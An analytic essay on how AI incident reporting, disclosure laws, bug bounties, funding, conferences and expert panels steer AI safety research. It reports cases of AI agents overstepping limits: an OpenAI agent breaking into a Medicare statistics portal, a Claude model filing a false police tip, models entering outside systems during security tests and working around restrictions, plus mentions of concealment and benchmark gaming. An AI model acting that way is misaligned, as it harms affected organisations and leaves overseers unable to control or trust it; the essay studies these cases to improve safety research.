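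The 59% depends heavily on one category, "violation of contextual norms", which covers 398 incidents. Snap's chatbot, for instance, discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues attribute such incidents to deployment, but a better-trained model might have avoided those topics. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues derived a similar category, along with hallucination, from implementation failures. Moving all 398 incidents to model behaviour would raise that group to 45% of the total and reduce deployment to 29%. Jiao and colleagues call their findings about causes provisional, because the people labelling the incidents agreed only moderately.

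In a case like Almendralejo, restricting the apps probably matters more than publishing more papers. The case for new research is stronger when harm builds up over time. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. In a relationship like that, every reply could pass a safety test while the conversations as a whole did harm. To study this, researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks or months, and the company that runs the chatbot usually has the fullest record of their conversations.

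## Could better reporting from deployed systems redirect research sooner?

When a company holds the fullest record of how its product fails, outside researchers can respond only to what the company, a victim or a journalist makes public. Before researchers take up a failure, somebody has to detect it, report it to the people affected or to an authority, publish an account of it and classify it with similar cases. In two 2026 cases, detection and reporting alone took almost twelve weeks.

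### Two slow reports

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to trace what followed. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

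On 18 July, the Anthropic model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police.

| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
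|---|---|---|
| Failure | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company tells the organisation affected | 10 September (83 days later) | 7 October (81 days later) |
| Public account | By 24 September (97 days) | By 9 October (83 days) |

The 7 October date comes from CBS News (2026), in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

Detection probably accounted for most of the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

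The government lost time too. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

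Both failures happened while the companies were running their own models, not while customers were using a product. Companies can search their own test records without reading anyone's private conversations, so some failures that happen during customer use may take longer to find. Companies may find others sooner because customers complain.

### From a report to a research paper

Incidents are hard to detect partly because there are so many transcripts to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into real outside systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts,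 had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious.

Published reports can omit details that researchers need. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers milder cases, leaves out the names of the organisations involved and some of the details. The organisations had asked for this, and Anthropic wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but the omissions make the failures harder for outsiders to reproduce.

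Incident databases can classify a case quickly once it is public. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare breach as Incident 1707, with five reports. The entry gives the date as 18 June, presumably because of the time difference. A search of the database in August would have found nothing, because nobody outside OpenAI was known to have noticed the breach.

Research can follow a disclosure quickly when the researchers already have the data. Anthropic disclosed its first three security cases on 30 July and published its analysis 41 days later. In one experiment, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions. Anthropic released the original transcript so that others could build on the work.

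Outsiders usually need longer. Suppose a university team read about the Medicare breach in late September, about three months after it happened, and spent four months on experiments and writing. With the usual wait of nearly seven months for a conference, the paper would appear about 14 months after the breach. If OpenAI had detected and disclosed the breach within a week, the total would fall to about 11 months. Posting a preprint would save more time, because the team wouldn't have to wait for the conference.

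Faster reporting would help research start only somewhat sooner on failures that become public anyway. The larger gain would come from reporting failures that outsiders would otherwise never hear about.

### What incident databases record

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database (AIID) so that engineers and product managers could learn from one another's mistakes, as people do in aviation. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the 962 incidents the database held in March 2025, along with 4,743 related reports, mostly from the news and trade press. AIAAIC, a similar public database, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also rely mainly on the press.

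A news story may report who was harmed without explaining why the system failed. The AIID's editors have tried to fill this gap by collecting public responses from the companies involved, but only 48 of the 962 incidents had one. Richards and colleagues found that incidents often drew few or no formal responses when a large technology company had both built and operated the system.

The databases have still supported some research. Richards and colleagues cite studies that used AIID cases to examine software bugs, monitoring of deployed models and threat assessment. They also cite a machine learning course in which working with the database made students feel more urgency about AI harms. It is unknown whether any of those students later chose a different research topic.

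Press coverage also affects which problems look important. Besides missing slow harms, the databases overrepresent dramatic events reported in English, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. A rising incident count could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists have become more interested in it.

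### Comparing trends

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate these explanations. An analyst first writes a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods:

harm rate = number of harms ÷ amount of exposure

The result falls into one of four categories. (Separate rules cover trends that stay flat.)

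| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Suppose newspapers report 40 harms from a chatbot with 10 million users, and a year later report 80 harms when it has 40 million users. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 4 to 2 per million users, so the trend is "mitigating". If newspapers cover only a tenth of the harms in both years, the true rates are ten times higher but still fall by half. Steady underreporting therefore doesn't change the trend, but a sudden increase in the share of cases that newspapers cover would distort it.

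An example from Mengesha and colleagues shows how unstable the counts can be. They searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 entries for 2025, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

Nearly all of that increase must come from three entries that each summarise many cases, since the other nine describe individuals or safety tests. One of the three draws on an OpenAI statement about how many users were affected. A single company statistic can therefore count for more than all the news stories about individual cases.

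This method could help researchers choose a topic by distinguishing harms that are becoming more frequent per user from harms that are increasing only because more people use the product. But it needs usage figures, which companies rarely publish. When experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no answer.

### Legal duties to report

The EU's AI Act has two rules on reporting serious incidents. Article 73 requires companies that supply or use "high-risk" AI systems to report them to national authorities, and Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report them to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

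The duty for high-risk systems had probably produced few reports by late 2026. An amendment in force since July postponed the Act's duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's narrower law, SB 53, applies to a handful of developers of the most advanced models and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. It doesn't require anyone to make the reports public. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with a duty to report AI incidents.

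Neither 2026 case clearly falls under these laws. The tip that a spam filter caught was not a catastrophe, and the Medicare breach might count only if regulators treated an agent breaking into a server as a loss of control. Even then, a confidential report would have reached officials, not researchers. Regulators could still redirect research by publishing anonymized summaries of the reports or funding work on problems they see repeatedly.

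### What companies accept and admit

Many software companies invite outsiders to report security flaws, and some pay a reward, known as a bug bounty. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw and that only 18% mentioned AI problems.

The policies that did mention AI accepted some problems far more readily than others:

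| Problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting past a model's safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies prefer problems they can verify and fix. OpenAI excluded false and harmful content from its bounty program partly because solving such problems "usually requires significant research". That is a sensible reason not to pay a bounty for each example, but the exclusion also filters out reports that could show researchers what to work on. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track such reports and share the data.

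They also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these companies and with papers from four security conferences. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such content. The papers were also mostly about technical attacks. Security conferences attract that kind of work, and the press probably covers misinformation more than less visible security flaws, so the real mismatch may be smaller.

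Research seems to have come before company policy more often than the reverse. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and in 2023 Google and Microsoft became the first companies to say explicitly that they accepted reports of such attacks. The seven-year gap may overstate the delay, because companies can accept reports of AI flaws under general rules. The coding company Cursor, for instance, fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy didn't mention AI. But the order of events gives little reason to think bug bounties drew researchers to the topic.

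Companies' public statements about risk offer researchers even less. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks in documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and from 100 others chosen at random from the next 900. They estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none of the risks, give or take about eight percentage points. Among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none.

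Five risks, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, accounted for more than half of all acknowledgements. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and 15% acknowledged the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The sample leaves out several leading developers because they weren't listed on a stock exchange. A company can also manage a risk without mentioning it.

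Mandatory disclosure can change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study in which British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report the figures. But a statement in an annual report that AI may discriminate gives researchers nothing to investigate. They need to know what happened, in which product and how often.

### Access to usage records

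Researchers could learn about problems in deployed systems directly if companies let them study usage data under set conditions, known as structured access. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies running high-risk applications provide event logs, traces of what the system did at each step, and records of each model's version, training methods and known limits. A researcher could then check whether a harmful pattern began with a particular version.

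Approved academics would get limited samples of the logs, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies already use similar logs to monitor their own products, so much of the technology exists.

Privacy is a serious objection, since people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. Strauss and colleagues would protect the event logs with differential privacy, but this works better for common problems than for rare ones. If each user can change a count by at most one, a standard method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. When ε is 0.1, the average error is 10, so researchers could easily see a problem that affected 5,000 users but couldn't distinguish one that affected five from the noise. Finding rare failures therefore requires somebody to look at more detailed records.

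Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to refuse to share data, so Strauss and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that share data and researchers who examine it. They compare this to American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from being sued for reporting in good faith.

Under the banking model, it is illegal to reveal that a report exists, which is a drawback for research. If the legal protection covers only the act of sharing, the logs may still be used in court and companies will hesitate to share them. But injured users may lose a way to seek compensation if the protection also covers the harm recorded in the logs.

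Embedded evaluators are a smaller version of structured access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded evaluators. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

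These arrangements limit how many people see private records. The January case, which surfaced while Anthropic was preparing transcripts for METR, suggests that outside scrutiny can also help detect problems. But a few evaluators can't study every kind of harm, and their main job is to assess the company's safety. As of early December 2026, both arrangements were too new to show whether they affect what other researchers study.

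### What aviation does differently

After a serious aviation accident, specialist investigators, such as those at the US National Transportation Safety Board, work out what went wrong and publish their findings. AI incident databases lack this kind of investigation. Richards and colleagues note that commercial flying has become much safer over the decades and that shared databases have received much of the credit.

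The drop in accidents doesn't prove that the reports changed what researchers studied. Airlines and manufacturers could have fixed the problems without any new research, and better engines, training and regulation must also have helped. The comparison with aviation is therefore a stronger argument for investigating AI failures than for expecting reports to redirect research.

The best example of an investigation leading to research comes from self-driving cars. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, regulators published detailed reports on the crash. A 2022 study by Carl Macrae, which Richards and colleagues describe, used these and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. One case can't show how often official reports lead to new research, but it shows what researchers can do when they have more than a news story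 to work from. Most incidents in the AIID have had no comparable official investigation.

### A pull towards visible harms

More reporting could make research less balanced if scientists focused on whatever had the most reports, because they would still be choosing problems that are easy to see. Measuring exposure, as Mengesha and colleagues suggest, helps compare harms that people can count, but it doesn't help with harms that are never reported.

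Reports of near misses can partly correct this. The Medicare breach did little known damage, but it is useful evidence about agents that ignore restrictions. In its October report, Anthropic described most of the behaviour it found as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. A rule that required companies to report only serious harm would miss many such cases.

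Near-miss reports can also cover only behaviour that somebody can detect. In the four security cases, Anthropic saw no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done. A model that concealed its actions might leave transcripts that looked harmless, so researchers would have to study concealment without waiting for an incident report.

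## Can funders, conferences and expert panels redirect research?

Researchers are unlikely to study concealment before it causes an incident unless someone gives them a reason. A funder can pay for the work, a conference can publish it, and an expert panel can persuade both that it matters. The best evidence is on funding. It does change what scientists study, but a small change takes a lot of money.

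### The price of moving a scientist

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's medical research. In the NIH's open competitions, scientists can propose almost any project that might improve health. The agency also issues targeted calls, which set money aside for topics it chooses.

Myers used text-matching software to measure how closely each call's aims resembled each scientist's earlier papers, and then looked at who applied. Across 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call, the average chance that the scientist would apply was about one in 1,800.

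Whether scientists applied for a funding call depended much more on its similarity to their earlier work than on the money it offered. In one version of the analysis, one standard deviation more similarity raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

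Myers then worked out a price. If scientists could change topic for free, they would crowd into whichever competition paid best until the expected awards were equal. A lasting difference therefore suggests that one competition costs more to enter:

extra cost of entering the targeted call = expected award from the targeted call − expected award from the open competition

Suppose an applicant can expect $150,000 from a targeted call and $100,000 from an open one, after allowing for the chance of rejection. If scientists don't rush to the targeted call, the extra time, equipment and effort it requires must be worth about $50,000 to them.

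Myers estimates that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which isn't a big move, takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. In Myers's example, a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys could stay close to that work by testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys. A project one standard deviation further away would be a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. According to an early version of the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), such a move costs an extra $1 million a year.

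If a fourfold increase amounts to an extra $1 million, the starting figure must be about $333,000. Then $20 million a year could fund 60 projects that scientists already wanted to do, or 15 that each moved a scientist by one standard deviation. A real funder could probably fund more than 15 such moves, because the people who apply tend to be those with the least distance to move.

The price may also include more than the cost of changing topic. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. Scientists may avoid some of those areas for other reasons, such as a lack of good methods. A funder that wants the gap filled has to pay to overcome that reluctance too, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole fourfold increase to the distance between topics.

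Myers concludes that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them, but the supporting evidence is uncertain. In one test, winning a targeted grant raised scientists' output, weighted by journal standing, by 5% to 18%, depending on what the analysis controlled for. Winning an open grant raised it by 6% to 8%, and chance could explain the difference between the two types of grant.

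### Would money go further in AI safety?

Changing direction may be easier in AI safety than in medicine. One piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, while some safety research needs only a computer and access to a model. AI safety is also growing mainly through new people, so funders can avoid much of the pivot penalty by supporting students who have no earlier topic to abandon.

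Myers's results suggest that a call for research on hijacked agents would work quickly, because it would attract people who already attack chatbots and would need to change their research only slightly. A call for studies that follow chatbot users for months would suit fewer machine learning researchers. The funder might do better to approach psychologists, who already know how to run such studies, than to pay machine learning researchers to learn.

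Safety funders also have limited reach, since only 16% of the safety papers counted for 2026 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. Researchers who wrote the rest may respond more to what conferences accept or what universities and companies reward.

### What a year added to the experts' list

Expert panels usually have little money of their own, so they depend on others to act on their advice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed a second meeting in May 2026 and appeared in July. Agents moved quickly up the experts' agenda between the two documents.

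| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verifying agents' identities online and logging their actions | Identifying agents and tracing their actions, as part of wider infrastructure for agents |
| Groups of agents | Studying failures that emerge when agents interact | Attacking groups of agents on purpose to find such failures |
| Access | Containing risky systems | Confining agents so that mistakes stay contained, and giving each agent only the access it needs |
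| Supervision | Monitoring AI systems, and using AI that isn't an agent to block unsafe actions | Monitoring agents and intervening while they run |
| Prompt injection | Not mentioned | A named priority |

The largest addition was a companion report on managing the risks of agents. It sets out ten principles, including that people should be able to interrupt an agent and that companies should test agents before deploying them. The experts acknowledge that the evidence is much stronger for some principles than for others. Research on systems of several agents, for example, is still at an early stage.

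The experts addressed the general risks of agents in good time but were slower on prompt injection. Their first meeting took place six months after Anthropic announced computer use, and the 2025 edition already warned that the spread of agents presented major new risks. Prompt injection became a named priority about three years after researchers first described its indirect form and seven months after reports of the first confirmed case outside the laboratory.

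Part of this delay comes from the schedule. Nearly 13 months passed between the two meetings, and the second report came out about two months later. A danger that became obvious in June 2025 would not have been added to the list for over a year.

The additions also followed events. The 2026 edition attributes its focus on agents to the surge in deployment during 2025 and the popularity of OpenClaw. It has a separate section on society's ability to withstand failures and misuse because incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. Research on agents was already growing fast by then, so any further growth would be weak evidence that the list had caused it.

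Earlier priority lists give little reason to expect a large effect. When American regulators named thirteen chemicals as high priorities in 2006, research on them as a group barely increased. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus described "model organisms" (models trained to misbehave) as important and underrepresented. Only five of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at three large conferences from 2019 to mid-2026 were mainly about such models. This is an early result, since many of those papers predate the list and a new project can take a year to publish.

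### Do experts repeat the existing agenda?

The way the Singapore Consensus was written favoured topics that already had supporters. Eight senior figures drafted the 2025 edition. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence backed by more than 30 governments, and on over a dozen existing research agendas, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other participants then commented on the draft. For a topic missing from every agenda to be included, someone had to notice the gap and persuade the others.

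All eight returned for the 2026 edition as part of a 14-member steering committee. The wider group changed much more, with only about 20 of the 94 ordinary contributors in 2026 also listed as individual contributors in 2025. New participants can bring new concerns, but they were again commenting on a draft that started from existing work.

Aiming for consensus has a similar effect, because a priority that nearly everyone accepts is more likely to survive several rounds of comments than one that a few people think is urgent. The 2026 edition groups its priorities into seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, but doesn't rank them, so a funder with money for two areas would still have to choose.

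An expert panel can tell funders where a lack of research isn't the main problem. On child safety and image-based abuse, the experts judge that the science is comparatively mature and that the bigger obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. They also believe existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. More papers on those problems might raise their share of research attention without making people much safer.

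Asking experts to rate risks separately is another way to set priorities. Saeri and colleagues did this in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts give their judgements over several rounds. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated the probability and severity of harm from 24 AI risks between 2025 and 2030. They expected the most severe harms from:

- AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or the ability to spread themselves
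- competition that leads companies or countries to neglect safety
- weapons and cyberattacks
- the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI
- false information.

Competition and concentrated power, two of the five risks that the other experts considered most severe, depend heavily on laws and institutions. The Singapore Consensus excludes policy research, so a funder who followed only the Consensus could miss much of the work relevant to those two risks. Technical conferences also publish little policy research. Only 34 of those 2,328 safety papers were mainly about policy, governance, strategy or forecasting, although researchers on these subjects can publish elsewhere.

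The Delphi study's 24 risks also came from existing work, a repository that combines 74 published frameworks, so the experts could rate only risks that somebody had already described.

The probabilities are harder to use than the ranking. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if current practices continue. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

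1 − 0.9^18 = 85%

Real AI risks overlap, so the true figure is lower. The study also counts very different events as catastrophes, including both a million deaths and a financial loss of $100 billion. Even so, three-quarters of the risks pass the threshold, so it doesn't help a funder choose among them.

A ranking by severity also leaves out how much research could reduce each risk. Experts might agree that a race between countries is extremely dangerous and still doubt that another hundred papers would slow it down. It would be more useful to survey experts on how much each risk would fall if a funder spent, for example, another $10 million on research into it.

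### How conferences make a topic publishable

Conferences influence research by making some projects easier to publish. When a call for papers names a topic, authors can expect at least some reviewers to know the subject. A workshop brings those reviewers together earlier and is usually more willing to accept unfinished work. A track for position papers lets people argue, without running new experiments, that a field has neglected something. Tracks for datasets and benchmarks give credit to people who build the tests that others need.

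Review criteria can matter as much as the topics a conference invites. If reviewers expect every defence to beat the previous best score, they will find it hard to accept a six-month study of how office workers use an agent. A conference could instead ask reviewers whether a study answers an important question with a suitable method. That would help research on deployed systems even if the call for papers stayed the same.

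A shared benchmark makes the next paper easier to write because the author doesn't have to invent a test. But a benchmark often appears because a topic is already popular. *RobustBench* was released in 2020, two years after researchers had counted more than fifty papers on defences against small changes to images. It may have kept people working on the problem, but it can't have caused the initial interest.

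Several safety benchmarks that test agents with real tools appeared in 2024, and many more papers on agents followed in 2025. Companies released most of the leading agents in the same two years, so researchers would probably have written more about agents even without the benchmarks.

Separating the two causes requires a comparison. Suppose a conference opens a track on agent security, and papers on the subject rise from 20 to 60 in two years, while papers on a similar subject without a track rise from 20 to 45. The track then accounts for at most about 15 of the 40 additional papers, and for fewer if some of those 15 would otherwise have appeared at another conference.

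The study of AlphaFold2, which used this kind of comparison, is good evidence that a free, shared resource can redirect scientists. But a safety benchmark is a weaker resource because it provides a way to score answers, while AlphaFold2 supplied the answers.

Researchers can also improve their benchmark scores without reducing the risk. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus describes a cycle in which people introduce benchmarks, raise their scores on them, game them and exhaust them. It also notes that agents are consistently less reliable in real tasks than their benchmark results suggest. Conference organizers who want to attract research to agent safety therefore need to keep replacing their tests and to reward people who check the results against real use.

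Competitions can attract work on a topic faster than tracks or benchmarks. The Consensus cites one in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems in use. That gave researchers a large collection of real weaknesses to study, but a contest may not lead anyone to keep working on the topic after it ends.

### The risk of chasing each alarm

A funder that responds to every new danger may have to absorb the losses from moving researchers again and again. Someone who leaves interpretability for agent security in 2026, and agent security for the next alarm in 2028, has to learn a new area twice and may suffer the pivot penalty both times. In *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, Dinerstein quotes a warning from Myers's study that lasting change would probably need "much larger, sustained levels of investments".

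The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can waste effort on a risk that turns out to be small, while waiting for clear evidence can leave society unprepared. Long-term research suffers most if funders always wait, because a problem that hasn't happened yet produces no incidents to justify a grant.

Agent foundations' share of attention has fallen, but the number of papers on it hasn't, so the falling share doesn't prove that long-term work has lost support. To detect overcorrection, a funder should check whether people and money have left a subject.

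In 2025, the Singapore Consensus gave the science of measuring AI risk its own section. The 2026 table of contents has no such section, although parts of the subject appear under evaluations. This is a small warning sign. Measurement is slow work that helps with almost every risk, including those nobody has thought of yet, so it is easy to neglect when there are more urgent things to discuss.

Broad calls for research can reduce the danger. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, the US Congress asked the NIH for research on the virus. According to Myers, the agency included a Zika vaccine in a wider call for measures against dangerous pathogens, which also covered other emerging viruses and drug-resistant bacteria. An AI funder could respond similarly to an incident like the Medicare breach by supporting work on agents that ignore restrictions instead of work on government websites.

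Funders could also test which approach works. In *Experimentation at NIH*, Myers (2023) pointed out that the NIH had not yet started experimenting with its own funding methods. Britain set up a Metascience Unit in 2024 that runs such experiments, according to the Institute for Progress, an American policy group. A safety funder could take applicants of similar quality who want to enter a neglected topic, randomly give half of them two-year grants and the other half five-year grants, and count how many in each group are still working on the topic in year seven.
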